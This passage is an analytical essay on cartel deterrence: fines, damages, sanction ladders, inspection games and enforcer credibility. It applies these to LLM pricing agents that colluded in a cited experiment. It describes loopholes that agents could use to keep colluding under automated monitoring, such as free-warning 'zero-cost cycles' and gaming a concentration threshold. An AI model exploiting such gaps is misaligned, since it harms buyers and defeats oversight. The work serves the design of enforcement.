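This evidence is limited, though, because each combination had only 12 markets, and the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in the results without leniency, which were equal. Fines of 4 and 8 are far from Becker's extreme, and the expected fine of 0.8 was well below the rent of about 3.7. The experiment therefore tested how fines discourage collusion that is still profitable, not what happens near the threshold. In an earlier auction experiment that Wandschneider reviews, Block and Gerety found that students,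 who disliked risk, responded more to heavier fines, while prisoners, who liked it, responded more to better detection.

### Fixed fines and damages

So far the sanction has been a fixed amount, but it can also depend on how much the cartel overcharges. Harrington compared the two kinds of penalty in a 2005 model of a cartel that chooses its prices over time. According to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), fixed fines do not change the cartel's long-run price, but damages based on the overcharge lower it. The price falls further when the law multiplies the damages or detection is more likely.

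The Cournot example shows why. Suppose the firms have divided the market and each sells x units of its own product at a price of 100 − x/2. With an expected fixed fine of pF, each earns an average of

60x − x²/2 − pF

The fine does not depend on x, so if the firms collude, their best choice is still 60 units at a price of 70, however large the fine. A fixed fine can deter the firms from colluding, but if they still collude, it gives them no reason to charge a lower price.

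Damages compensate buyers for the overcharge, which is the price minus the competitive 63.3, on every unit sold. Let z be the probability of paying multiplied by the number of times over that the firm has to pay. Each firm then earns an average of

60x − x²/2 − z(36.7x − x²/2)

and its best quantity is

x = (60 − 36.7z)/(1 − z)

As z rises, the firm sells more and charges less, because part of any extra overcharge goes back to the buyers. The price reaches the competitive level when z is about 0.36. The table lists the prices when the chance of a sanction is 0.1 per round.

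| Sanction, if the firms still collude | Price |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0 |
| Fixed fine of any size | 70.0 |
| Any percentage of the round's profit | 70.0 |
| 30 per cent of the round's sales | 70.6 |
| Damages equal to the overcharge | 68.7 |
| Three times the overcharge | 65.0 |
| Four times the overcharge | 63.3 |

A fine set as a percentage of profit does not affect the price, because the quantity that maximises profit also maximises any fixed share of it. A fine on sales slightly raises the price, since a firm can reduce the fine by selling less.

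Damages deter more when they cover the whole life of the cartel, because a firm that escapes detection this round may still have to pay for this round's overcharge later. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the chance of paying, after discounting, rises from p = 0.1 to p/(1 − (1 − p)δ), or about 0.53. Even single damages then bring the price down to 63.3.

At that price the firms can still gain by dividing the market, because each makes only what it can make cheaply. Damages keep buyers from paying more than they would under competition, but the firms keep part of their gain from collusion, earning 1,711 each instead of 1,444.

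Fines and damages differ less in two situations. If a higher price makes detection more likely, a fixed fine also encourages the cartel to charge less. If firms are impatient, a fixed fine can make full market division unstable, and they may then settle for a milder arrangement.

In the United States, buyers who win a cartel case can claim three times their damages, while European Union law does not allow multiple damages. Herzing and Häckner simulated a move from the European penalties to the American standard. According to Stockholm University's *Mathias Herzing and Jonas Häckner publish in International Review of Law and Economics* (2022), they found that the move would mainly change how intensively the authority enforces the law and would affect collusion less. When p depends on S in this way, tripling S does not triple the expected sanction.

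### Are real cartel fines large enough?

Under its 2006 guidelines, the European Commission takes up to 30 per cent of a firm's yearly sales in the affected market, multiplies it by the number of years the firm took part, and adds an "entry fee" of 15 to 25 per cent of a year's sales. It can then adjust the fine for aggravating or mitigating circumstances, but the total may not exceed 10 per cent of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year. Sentences under the American guidelines also depend on the volume of affected commerce.

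If the rounds in the Cournot example are months, each colluding firm has sales of 50,400 a year. If the yearly chance of detection is 15 per cent, a sanction must be about 26,400 to deter collusion. At the highest European rates, the fine before the cap is applied exceeds this amount after about a year of collusion. With both rates at 15 per cent, it takes two and a half years.

For a firm that sells only in the affected market, the cap limits the fine to 5,040, or about 14 months' rent, however long it colluded. The entry fee alone would exceed that. A fine of 26,400 is possible only if the firm's total turnover is more than five times its sales in the affected market. The European formula can therefore deter a diversified company from joining a cartel without deterring its specialised rival, though deterring either firm is enough to prevent a cartel of two.

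Early studies concluded that European fines were well below what was needed to deter cartels. Allain, Boyer and colleagues objected that some of these studies wrongly combined a cartel's lifetime profit with its chance of detection in a single year. They compared the European Commission's fines from 2005 to 2012 with a corrected benchmark and found that between 30 and 80 per cent were large enough to deter.

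The range is wide because the benchmark depends on how much cartels raise prices, how strongly buyers respond and what profit margins would have been under competition. The calculations use price increases of 5 to 30 per cent and a 15 per cent yearly chance of detection. Estimates of that chance come from cartels that authorities caught. If the true chance for all cartels is 5 per cent, fines would need to be about three times as large, and many of the fines that passed the test would fail it.

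Private claims add to the sanction, but not reliably. By the end of 2020, courts in 30 European countries had awarded damages in 58 of 299 cartel cases and dismissed 134.

The total loss appears larger when measured by share prices. Aguzzoni and colleagues found that the Commission's actions reduced the market value of cartel members by about 3 to 4.5 per cent, and that fines explained less than a tenth of the fall. They suspect that most of the fall reflected the end of the cartel's profits. If so, that part does not belong in S, because losing collusive profits only returns a firm to where it would have been by competing, and the deterrence inequality already allows for that. Counting it as a penalty would greatly overstate how tough enforcement is.

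The Commission can also raise a fine by up to 100 per cent for each earlier infringement. Between 2010 and 2019 it classed only seven of 272 fined firms as repeat offenders. It raised the fines of six by 50 per cent and that of the seventh by 60 per cent.

### A sanction ladder for AI agents

The market institution of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues relies much more on escalation. Its sanction ladder starts with a public warning, rises through three levels of fine and ends with suspension from the market. The fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. At the lowest rate, the minimum matters only when the firm earns less than about $571 in the round. The table shows how likely each sanction would have to be, in every round a firm colludes, to deter market division without the others.

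| Sanction | Loss to a firm earning 1,800 | Smallest p that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0 | None |
| 35 per cent fine | 630 | 0.56 |
| 75 per cent fine | 1,350 | 0.26 |
| 100 per cent fine | 1,800 | 0.20 |
| Five-round suspension | 7,222 | 0.05 |

Without discounting, the figure for suspension is five rounds of competitive profit. With discounting, the required p is about 0.07 for a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.25 for one with a discount factor of 0.5. The suspension therefore deters an impatient firm less than the 100 per cent fine does. It also gives the other firm a temporary monopoly.

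Firms can move back down the ladder. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm earns a credit if it keeps the market competitive for two rounds in a row. It can hold up to three credits and spend one to lower its fine by a level. Lowering a fine from 75 per cent to 35 per cent raises the p needed for deterrence from 0.26 to 0.56.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues include these routes back so that a sanctioned firm has a reason to comply instead of hiding its collusion. Recovery also requires that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, be no higher than 0.65. If this were the only test, firms could pass it while colluding. For example, each could make 77 per cent of its own product and 23 per cent of its rival's, and cut total output until the price reached 71. They would keep a rent of about 222, over 60 per cent of the rent from full market division.

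### Why a free warning cannot deter fully

On a ladder, detection has two costs. The firm pays the immediate fine, and it moves to a rung where the next detection will cost more. Let f_k be the fine on rung k, and V_k the present value of everything that a firm on that rung can expect to earn. A firm that competes stays on its rung and gets

π_N + δV_k

A firm that colludes gets

π_C − p·f_k + δ[(1 − p)V_k + pV_{k+1}]

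Competing is at least as good if

p[f_k + δ(V_k − V_{k+1})] ≥ Δπ

This is the original inequality with S replaced by the expression in square brackets. The second term in that expression is the value of the firm's good standing.

A warning carries no fine, so it can deter a firm only if V₁, the value of having a warning, is lower than V₀, the value of a clean record. Suppose the ladder deters a firm with a clean record. The firm then competes in every round, and V₀ is the value of competing forever. But a firm with a warning can also compete forever, so V₁ is at least as large as V₀. The firm therefore loses nothing when it is warned, and the inequality would require zero to be at least Δπ. The ladder thus cannot deter a firm with a clean record, however heavy the later sanctions are.

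The same reasoning applies on higher rungs. If fines rise with each rung and firms cannot return to a lower one, a firm colludes on every rung where p times the fine is less than the rent and stops at the first rung where it is not. Heavier sanctions on later rungs do not make it stop sooner, because it can always start complying just before they apply. The table shows the result for a patient firm (δ = 0.9) on the ladder of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, assuming each detection moves the firm up one rung.

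| Chance of detection per round | The firm stops when it next faces | Average rounds of collusion | Present value gained by colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 35 per cent fine | 1.7 | 556 |
| 0.3 | 75 per cent fine | 6.7 | 1,290 |
| 0.2 | 100 per cent fine | 15 | 1,923 |
| 0.1 | Suspension | 40 | 2,959 |

The free warning lets firms keep prices high for only a round or two when detection is good. If detection is poor, firms collude for a long time and pay several fines that are too small to stop them.

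Restoration lets firms collude repeatedly without ever paying a fine. If a warning lapses after r rounds of competition, they can collude until they are warned, compete until the warning lapses, and start again. With p at 0.6 and r at 2, they spend 45 per cent of rounds colluding and gain an average of 162 a round. Even if detection were certain, they would collude in one round out of three. Restoration does give firms on the higher rungs a reason to comply, but part of that reason is the prospect of another free warning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that future tests should look for.

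To deter collusion from the start, the fine for a first detection must be at least Δπ/p. Adding a heavier sanction for repeated detections does not deter a firm that never reaches it.

### Reasons to start gently

An authority may still prefer to begin with a warning, because it will flag some competing firms by mistake. Suppose a warning lasts six rounds, and a firm pays a fine only if the authority detects it again within that time. A competing firm with a 0.1 chance of being flagged each round then pays a fine in about 3 rounds out of 100 instead of 10. A firm that colludes continuously, with a 0.6 chance of detection each round, pays in about 30 instead of 60. Colluding firms now pay fines about nine times as often as competing ones, up from six times. If the authority can raise its fines to make up for imposing them less often, starting with a warning therefore does less damage to competing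 firms.

A warning also informs a firm, which may not know which behaviour breaks the rule or may believe that nobody is watching. The notices that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sent to their agents named the patterns under review, gave each firm's status and explained how to recover it. This information can change the behaviour of a firm that misunderstood the rule or underestimated p, but not of one that knew both and was colluding only until its first warning.

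Escalation also preserves marginal deterrence. If the first offence brings the maximum penalty, the authority cannot threaten a firm with a heavier one for offending again.

Graduated sanctions are one of the design principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that successfully manage shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies her principles to organisations that use AI agents, with graduated sanctions in a prisoner's dilemma as a worked example. But success in the communities Ostrom studied is limited evidence that graduated sanctions would deter firms that care only about profit. Even a token penalty can damage a person's reputation among neighbours who depend on each other, whereas a warning deters such a firm only if it changes what the firm expects to earn.

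The length of the warning period determines the trade-off between these aims. The table compares firms that collude until warned and then wait for the warning to lapse (p = 0.6) with a non-colluding firm that the authority flags by mistake in one round out of ten.

| Rounds until a warning lapses | Rounds in which the firms collude | Average rent per round | Rounds in which a competing firm pays a fine |
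|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 162 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 22% | 77 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 3% | 11 | 5.0% |

A warning that lasts 50 rounds removes almost all the gain from repeated collusion, but a firm that doesn't collude pays about three times as many mistaken fines as it would if warnings lapsed after two rounds.

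## Whether the enforcer will carry out the threat

Every sanction discussed so far depends on an authority that looks for collusion. The deterrence inequality treats the probability of a sanction, p, as given, but p depends on whether the authority pays for audits, and an authority that expects firms to comply has little reason to do so.

### The inspection game

The inspection game is the standard model of this choice. In the version below, the two firms in the Cournot example decide together whether to divide the market or compete, and the authority decides at the same time whether to audit them. An audit costs 200 and always shows correctly whether the firms colluded. The sanction is 1,800 per firm. Part of it repays buyers the 889 they lose from collusion, and the authority gains nothing from the rest. If collusion goes undetected, the authority counts the buyers' loss as its own.

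| | Authority audits | Authority does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms collude** | Each firm earns 0, authority loses 200 | Each firm earns 1,800, authority loses 889 |
| **Firms compete** | Each firm earns 1,444, authority loses 200 | Each firm earns 1,444, authority loses nothing |

If the authority always audits, the firms compete. But then the authority could save 200 by not auditing, and if it doesn't audit, the firms collude, which makes an audit worthwhile again. In the only Nash equilibrium, each side uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

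Those probabilities must leave the other side indifferent, because otherwise it would choose one action for certain. If the authority audits with probability a, a firm is indifferent when

1,800 − a × 1,800 = 1,444

so a = Δπ/S, or about 0.20. If the firms collude with probability v, the authority loses 200 by auditing and 889v by not auditing. It is indifferent when v is 200/889, or 0.225.

The expected sanction in this equilibrium is 356, which equals the rent. The condition pS ≥ Δπ therefore holds, but the firms still collude in more than a fifth of rounds.

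The collusion rate depends only on the authority's own costs and benefits, so changing the sanction S changes the audit rate but not the collusion rate.

| Change | Audit rate | Rounds with collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| Sanction doubled to 3,600 | 0.10 | 22.5% |
| Competing firms receive a subsidy of 178 a round | 0.10 | 22.5% |
| Cost of an audit cut to 80 | 0.20 | 9% |

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved the general result for a game between the police and the public. A heavier penalty lowers the frequency of enforcement but not the frequency of violations, and rewards for good behaviour have the same effect. He calls the belief that heavier penalties reduce violations the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. People who commit it treat the chance of being caught as independent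 of what the public does, like the chance of rain, but the police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds.

Tsebelis accepts that a heavier penalty may reduce violations in the short run. Suppose the authority doubles the sanction to 3,600 and at first keeps auditing a fifth of rounds. The expected sanction is then 711, and the firms stop colluding. The authority finds nothing and audits less, and collusion returns once the audit rate drops below 0.10.

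In the new equilibrium, the authority spends 20 a round on audits instead of 40, but undetected collusion costs it 180 instead of 160, so its total loss is still 200 a round.

Even in this simple game, the result holds only for some sanctions and audit costs. With a sanction of 300, which is less than the rent, the firms collude in every round even though the authority audits every round. Raising the sanction to 500 cuts collusion to 22.5 per cent, and further increases have no effect on collusion. If an audit costs more than 889, the authority never audits, so no sanction deters collusion.

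Critics also questioned whether the game describes law enforcement well. In an exchange published as Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco objected that the police and the public meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook argued that a model with two players is too small. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that the result holds in some versions of the game and fails in others. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same result in a model where neither side has full information about the other and in one with more than two options. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and concluded that severity may matter. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) revisits the dispute with evolutionary game theory.

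The result is therefore a warning about authorities that decide each time whether an audit is worth its cost. The result may not hold if the authority gains from fines or can commit in advance to an audit policy.

### When the authority gains from fines

Tsebelis (1990) concluded in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police. One way to do so is to let the enforcer keep part of the fine, which makes audits more attractive as fines rise.

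Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov (2024), in *Green antitrust conundrum*, study an inspector who keeps the entire fine. In their model, a regulator may allow firms to collude so that they can afford a cleaner technology. If the technology is expensive, the firms need to charge a high price to pay for it. If it is cheap, a high price violates the terms of the exemption. Only the firms know the cost. After seeing a high price, the inspector decides whether to pay d for an investigation, which brings in a fine of g if the firms have cheated.

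Let ρ be the probability that the technology is expensive. When ρ is below (g − d)/g, firms with cheap technology charge the high price with probability

ρd / ((1 − ρ)(g − d))

A larger fine g reduces the probability of cheating. If ρ is 0.5 and an investigation costs 200, the probability is 12.5 per cent with a fine of 1,800 and 5.9 per cent with a fine of 3,600. If ρ is above the limit, the inspector never investigates because too few high prices are unjustified, so the firms always cheat when they can.

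The same change works in the Cournot example. If the authority keeps a tenth of what the two firms pay, a successful audit is worth 889 plus 360, and the firms collude in 16 per cent of rounds instead of 22.5. Doubling the sanction now lowers the collusion rate to 12.4 per cent.

An authority funded by fines stops auditing when there is nobody to fine, so some collusion always remains. It also gains from sanctioning firms that were competing, so wrongful sanctions may become more common. Paying enforcers does not help in every model. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) presents one in which it increases crime.

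### Committing to an audit rate

Suppose instead that the authority can commit to auditing slightly more often than Δπ/S, whatever it expects to find. At a rate of 0.20, just above the exact threshold of 0.198, each firm earns slightly more by competing, so collusion stops. The audits cost 40 a round and buyers lose nothing, whereas an authority that decides case by case loses 200.

Becker's reasoning then applies again. Doubling the sanction halves the audit rate needed and saves the authority 20 a round, this time without more undetected collusion. His theory assumes that the authority will audit as often as it planned.

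A commitment can also be wastefully strict. Hashimzade and colleagues consider an inspector who promises to investigate every high price. This ends cheating, but the inspector pays for every investigation and never collects a fine. In the Cournot example, auditing every round would cost 200, the same as the authority's loss without a commitment.

They find that society should sometimes prefer this promise when investigations are expensive. If the inspector would otherwise investigate only some high prices, a higher investigation cost makes the promise more expensive to keep, but it also makes an inspector with discretion less willing to investigate, so firms cheat more. If society weighs the inspector's budget and the harm from cheating equally, the promise is better when the cost of an investigation plus the harm from a violation exceeds the fine.

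Hashimzade and colleagues point to the British tax authority as a possible example of such a switch. It began systematically analysing small firms' claims for research tax relief and found that about 25.8 per cent of claims for 2020–21 were incorrect or fraudulent. That figure includes honest mistakes, which a threat of investigation may not prevent.

### Auditing to learn

An authority that cannot commit to auditing in advance may still have a reason to keep auditing. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model opportunities to break the rules that come and go, such as an accounting loophole that opens and later closes. The authority cannot see whether the loophole is open, but it knows that it is open if it catches a violation. The longer it monitors without catching anyone, the more likely it is that the loophole has closed.

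An agent who finds an opportunity to violate does so if the chance of detection is below b/γ, where b is the gain and γ is the penalty. This is the same threshold as Δπ/S, with b in place of Δπ and γ in place of S.

An authority that ignores its records faces the ordinary inspection game, in which a heavier penalty does not reduce violations. An authority that uses its records but considers only the present has the same average loss as if it had kept none, because it monitors less when the risk looks low and so learns little about whether the risk has returned. A forward-looking authority also values the information an audit provides, so it monitors at levels of risk where the immediate benefit alone would not justify monitoring.

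This extra monitoring restores Becker's prediction that heavier penalties reduce violations. In the simple game, the authority is willing to audit only when the collusion rate reaches 22.5 per cent. If a heavier sanction pushes collusion below that rate, audits stop and collusion returns to where it was. The forward-looking authority, by contrast, reduces its monitoring gradually as violations become rarer. When the penalty rises, its existing monitoring is more than enough to deter, so violations fall. They settle at a lower rate, where monitoring has dropped to the level just sufficient to deter under the new penalty.

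Che and colleagues state that a heavier penalty has no effect on violations under the short-sighted policy either, but their formula for that violation rate includes a term that varies with the penalty. The two policies differ more clearly in the authority's losses. A heavier penalty does not reduce a short-sighted authority's losses, and a forward-looking authority does better whenever monitoring is worthwhile.

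The advantage disappears if agents can see the same detection records as the authority. They then adjust to every change in its beliefs, and the authority never gains more from further monitoring than the monitoring costs. The model also assumes a large population in which each agent rarely gets an opportunity. Two firms that meet the same authority every month would know much of its record from their own experience, so the result may not apply to a long-lived cartel.

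### Audits that find nothing

If a commitment to audit deters collusion, the audits look like a waste of money. In the Cournot example, the authority that audits a fifth of rounds spends 40 a round and never finds a case. If a legislature cuts the audits for that reason, collusion returns and the audits seem worthwhile again.

A high success rate can make enforcement look like a stronger deterrent than it is. Che and colleagues cite New York City's inspections of illegally divided homes, where data analysis raised the share of inspections that ended in an order to vacate from 13 per cent to more than 70, because inspectors had become better at choosing buildings. If a programme deterred landlords from illegally dividing homes, inspectors would find hardly any.

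An authority that wants to defend its budget therefore needs evidence from the market as well as a count of cases. The count would be zero both if deterrence works and if audits are missing firms that divide the market, but in the Cournot example the price is 63.3 in the first situation and 70 in the second.

### The capacity trap

An authority also needs the means to carry out its threat. If it has staff for only one audit in ten rounds, it cannot reach the audit rate of 0.20 that a sanction of 1,800 requires, so it would need a sanction of more than 3,556.

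An authority with enough staff can still fail to deter firms if they doubt that it has enough. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies a firm that does not know which of two inspectors it faces. A constrained inspector rarely carries out an audit, whatever it does. A functioning inspector chooses how hard to try, but even at full effort some audits do not happen. The firm sees only whether an audit takes place.

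Each round without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained, so the audit rate it expects falls even though the inspector's real capacity has not changed. After enough such rounds, the firm violates even if a functioning inspector is making its greatest effort. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A constrained authority audits in 5 per cent of rounds, and a functioning one working at full effort audits in 30 per cent. The firm at first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the authority is constrained, and it updates this estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

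| Rounds in a row without an audit | Firm's belief that the authority is constrained | Audit rate the firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 46% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 84% | 0.09 |

With a sanction of 1,800, a firm that considers only the current round starts to collude after the fourth missed audit. An authority working at full effort has a 24 per cent chance of missing four in a row, so bad luck alone can lead the firm to collude.

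In Lukyanov's model, a firm that the inspector catches also loses all its future business. A patient firm may therefore keep complying for longer, and it can take a very large number of missed audits to guarantee a violation. An audit also weakens the firm's belief that the authority is constrained. In the example, a single audit after four rounds without one lowers that belief from 46 to 12 per cent and raises the expected audit rate to 0.27. Even an audit that finds nothing can therefore support deterrence, because it shows that the authority can audit.

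Making enforcement more even may also help. Suppose a constrained authority audits in 15 per cent of rounds and a functioning one in 27.5 per cent. The firm's initial expectation is still 0.25, but it now takes 12 rounds in a row without an audit, instead of 4, to bring the expected rate below the threshold. Lukyanov finds that a higher minimum capacity keeps the expected rate higher after a given run of silence at full effort, but does not show that it always delays violations when firms are patient.

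### Automatic enforcement

Software can remove the decision about whether to audit. In the Cournot experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the software issues a manifest in each run with enforcement before the firms make any decisions. This machine-readable file lists every status a firm can have, the sanctions attached to each status, and the procedure for moving a firm from one status to another. During the run, the software can make only the changes that the file allows, and it records each of them in a log that permits additions but no deletions.

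Such a system commits the authority in a way that a public promise does not. The software checks the market in every round, even if it found nothing in the previous fifty, and it cannot drop a case as a favour. Firms also have less reason to doubt its capacity to enforce, because they receive a notice in every round showing their own status and their rival's. One firm's notice in round 25 listed $3,028.20 in penalties paid so far.

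Automation also makes checks cheaper, which would help even without a commitment. If an audit in the inspection game cost 1 instead of 200, an authority with full discretion would leave collusion in only about 0.1 per cent of rounds. This saving applies to screening market data. If a person must investigate each flagged firm to avoid wrongful sanctions, the investigation is still expensive, and someone must still decide whether to carry it out.

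The researchers wrote the rules for the experiment, but the manifest does not determine who writes them. They adjusted the detection thresholds in pilot runs. To choose the fines and credits, they tried a small set of candidates, discarded those that failed to reduce severe market division, and tested the best ones on a second family of models. They then fixed the rules before collecting the results they reported. In a real market, the firms bound by the rules would have reason to lobby over each of these choices, because a slightly looser threshold can allow a profitable form of collusion.

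The rules are also fixed only for the length of a run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want institutions to be easy to revise when agents find loopholes, and they leave the rules for making revisions to future work. Easy revision conflicts with keeping the threat credible, because an operator that can quickly close a loophole can also quickly cancel a fine, and firms that expect it to do so will discount the threat.

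The software identifies each set of rules by a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders can use the digest to discover an amendment, but it cannot prevent one or stop the operator from switching the software off.

Whether an operator would want to switch the enforcement software off depends partly on how the operator makes money. Suppose a private marketplace runs the Cournot market and charges 5 per cent of sales. It earns 464 a round under competition and 420 under market division, so it has a modest reason to enforce the rule. If it instead charged 5 per cent of the sellers' profits, it would earn 144 under competition and 180 under market division, so it would earn more by leaving the software off.

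### Who enforces against the enforcer

A supervisor could penalise an authority that neglects its duty, but the expected penalty must again exceed the gain from neglect. If the authority saves 200 by skipping a required audit and the supervisor checks one round in ten, the penalty must be more than 2,000. The supervisor's checks also cost money and find nothing when the authority behaves, so the supervisor has a similar reason to skip them and would need supervision too.

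Heavy sanctions add to the difficulty by giving firms more reason to bribe officials. When an audit uncovers collusion in the Cournot example, the two firms together would pay up to 3,600 to have the case dropped. Doubling the sanction doubles that amount, while the official's salary stays the same.

The chain of supervisors need not go on forever. Colluding firms that use a penal code need no higher authority, because a firm that refuses to carry out a punishment is itself punished. An authority can likewise have a reason to carry out its threats if failing to do so would leave it worse off later, which is why Bianco's objection that the game is repeated matters.

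Suppose a public lottery selects a fifth of rounds for an audit, so that everyone can see if the authority skips one. Suppose also that after any skipped audit the firms stop believing the promise, and both sides return to the equilibrium of the one-round game. Skipping an audit saves the authority 200 now and costs it 160 in every later round, the difference between losing 200 and spending 40. It keeps auditing if

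160δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 200

where δ is now the authority's own discount factor. This requires δ to be at least 0.56. An official who expects to leave next year, or a government facing an election, may fall short of it.

The calculation also depends on how quickly the firms learn that the authority has skipped audits. If they learn only after five rounds, the authority can save money for five rounds before it loses their trust, and δ must be at least about 0.81. A public log of audits shortens this delay if someone outside the authority reads it. Buyers have a reason to read it, because they lose 889 in every round of undetected collusion.

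## Obeying from self-interest and obeying from an internal norm

The calculations so far apply to firms that care only about profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that their deterrence condition "does not require internalised norm-following", because agents that would collude without enforcement can still do best by complying. An internal norm is a rule that an agent follows for its own sake, so that the agent is worse off for breaking it even if nobody finds out. Many people and some firms seem to have such norms, and they may respond to sanctions differently from agents that don't.

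### The argument without norms

The argument that sanctions are enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each agent chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff.
2. With sanctions included, competing pays more than colluding.
3. The agents know this.
4. Therefore, the agents compete.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an objection has to show that one of them is false.

| Premise | Objections |
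|---|---|
| Agents choose what pays them most | Some agents make mistakes, dislike risk or care about things other than profit |
| Competing pays more | Detection is too unlikely, the firm cannot pay, or the authority stops auditing |
| Agents know this | They misjudge p or S, or a newly announced fine changes what they expect to happen |

The inspection game, for example, is an objection to the premise that competing pays more, and the capacity trap is an objection to the premise that the agents know it does.

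The premise about payoffs is often false of people. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”*, notes that Americans pay far more tax than would maximise their expected income. In experiments, many people follow moral rules, give to strangers and pay to punish bad behaviour even when they can expect no reward. But an authority that wants compliance has no problem with taxpayers who are more honest than the premise implies.

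The stronger conclusion that agents will comply whatever they value requires the further assumption that none of their other motives favours collusion. A manager who feels loyal to other cartel members, or who resents the authority, might collude even at a loss.

### The internal cost of breaking a rule

Let n be the internal cost of one round of collusion, measured by the profit that the agent would give up to avoid breaking the rule. The deterrence condition becomes

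pS + n ≥ Δπ

Setting n = 0 gives the inequality without norms. As long as n is never negative, a sanction that deters an agent with no norm also deters an otherwise identical agent that has one.

The agent bears n whenever it colludes, whether or not the authority detects the collusion, so n is not multiplied by p. If p is 0.1, an internal cost of 100 deters as much as an extra sanction of 1,000. In the Cournot example, where Δπ is 356, an expected sanction of 256 is enough to deter a firm with an n of 100. The 35 per cent fine of 630 then deters this firm if p is at least 0.41, compared with 0.56 for a firm with no norm.

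A cartel also needs every member to take part, so one firm with a strong norm against collusion can prevent it. Suppose that 30 per cent of managers would refuse to collude at any profit. If managers are matched at random, both are willing in 49 per cent of two-firm markets, but all five are willing in only 17 per cent of markets with five firms, the number in the lysine cartel.

Whether a firm's manager refuses to collude may not be a matter of chance, however. In the Cournot example, a manager who refuses earns the owners 1,444 a round instead of 1,800, so they have a reason to find a less scrupulous one. Bowles similarly argues that if incentives let selfish people exploit civic-minded ones, others are less likely to copy the motives of the civic-minded.

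Some internal norms help cartels. A manager may think it wrong to break a promise, including a promise to fix prices. With a discount factor of 0.5, market division in the Cournot example becomes unstable once the expected sanction exceeds 156, because a firm gains 200 in the round when it breaches. If the firm's aversion to breaking its word is equivalent to a loss of 100, the gain falls to 100 and the arrangement remains stable until the expected sanction reaches 256.

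The political scientists Crawford and Ostrom (1995) draw a similar distinction between internal and external costs in *A Grammar of Institutions*. They add "delta parameters" to a game's payoffs to represent what a person gains by obeying a prescription or loses by breaking it. Some are internal, such as pride or guilt, and others are external, such as other people's approval or disapproval. The n in the inequality corresponds to the internal cost of breaking a rule. Disapproval works more like part of S, since other people can't disapprove of a breach until they find out about it.

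Their grammar also divides the statements that govern behaviour into rules, norms and shared strategies. A rule specifies who must, may or must not do what, under which conditions, and what happens otherwise (the "or else"). A norm has no "or else", and a shared strategy also has no "must", "may" or "must not". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the rules of their market in an extended version of this format, and their main rule has six parts.

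| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Each firm |
| Deontic | is obliged |
| Aim | to choose quantities independently |
| Object | when it decides how much to make |
| Condition | The monitoring software detects evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | The firm's status changes from active to warning |

An agent with no internal norm responds only to the last two parts. If the researchers deleted the words "is obliged", the agent's payoffs would stay the same, so its choices would too. Those words matter most to an agent that has internalised the rule.

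This rule's condition is that collusion is detected, not just that it occurs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain that the condition specifies when the institution evaluates the norm, which makes sense for software that can act only on evidence. But the rule attaches no consequence to collusion the software misses, so only an internal norm could prevent it.

### Knaves, bad men and the internal point of view

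The idea of designing rules for people without norms is much older than the economics of crime. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume advised lawmakers to design constitutions as if everyone were a knave who cared only about private interest. Bowles describes modern mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises incentives for self-interested people, as an application of this advice.

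Hume did not think that everyone was a knave. In the same essay, *Of the Independency of Parliament*, he admits that it seems strange for a maxim to be true in politics but false in fact. Part of his explanation is that people are more honest in private than when they act as a group. Concern for honour restrains individuals, he argues, but much less so when their own party will approve of whatever serves its interests. The same could be true of executives who meet only with others in the same cartel.

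In his lecture *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used a similar figure for a different purpose. He told law students that to understand the law, as distinct from morality, they should look at it as a "bad man" would, who wants to know only what the courts will do to him. He asked what difference such a person would see between a fine for doing something and a tax on it. A fine and a tax of the same amount have the same effect in the deterrence inequality, because S includes the amount the firm pays but not the reason for the payment.

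The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to theories of this kind in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart argues that most drivers treat a red light as a reason to stop and criticise drivers who ignore it. He calls this attitude the internal point of view. An outside observer who records only that drivers usually stop at red lights, and that the police often punish those who don't, leaves it out. Without it, he thinks, one cannot explain the difference between having an obligation and being forced to hand over money to a gunman.

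Hart's argument concerns what legal rules are, and it does not contradict any of the three premises. A firm that sees the law only as a threat, as the gunman's victim sees the gun, will still compete if competing pays more than colluding. Hart also accepts that a legal system can exist even if many citizens obey only out of fear, but he thinks that its officials, at least, must accept the rules as common standards for their work. This bears on the problem of who supervises the supervisors, because officials who audit out of a sense of duty may not need anyone above them to penalize neglect.

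Hart also asks why legal theory should concentrate on the bad man and neglect the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if somebody tells him what it is. A warning that carries no penalty may be enough to make him comply.

### Where the two kinds of agent behave differently

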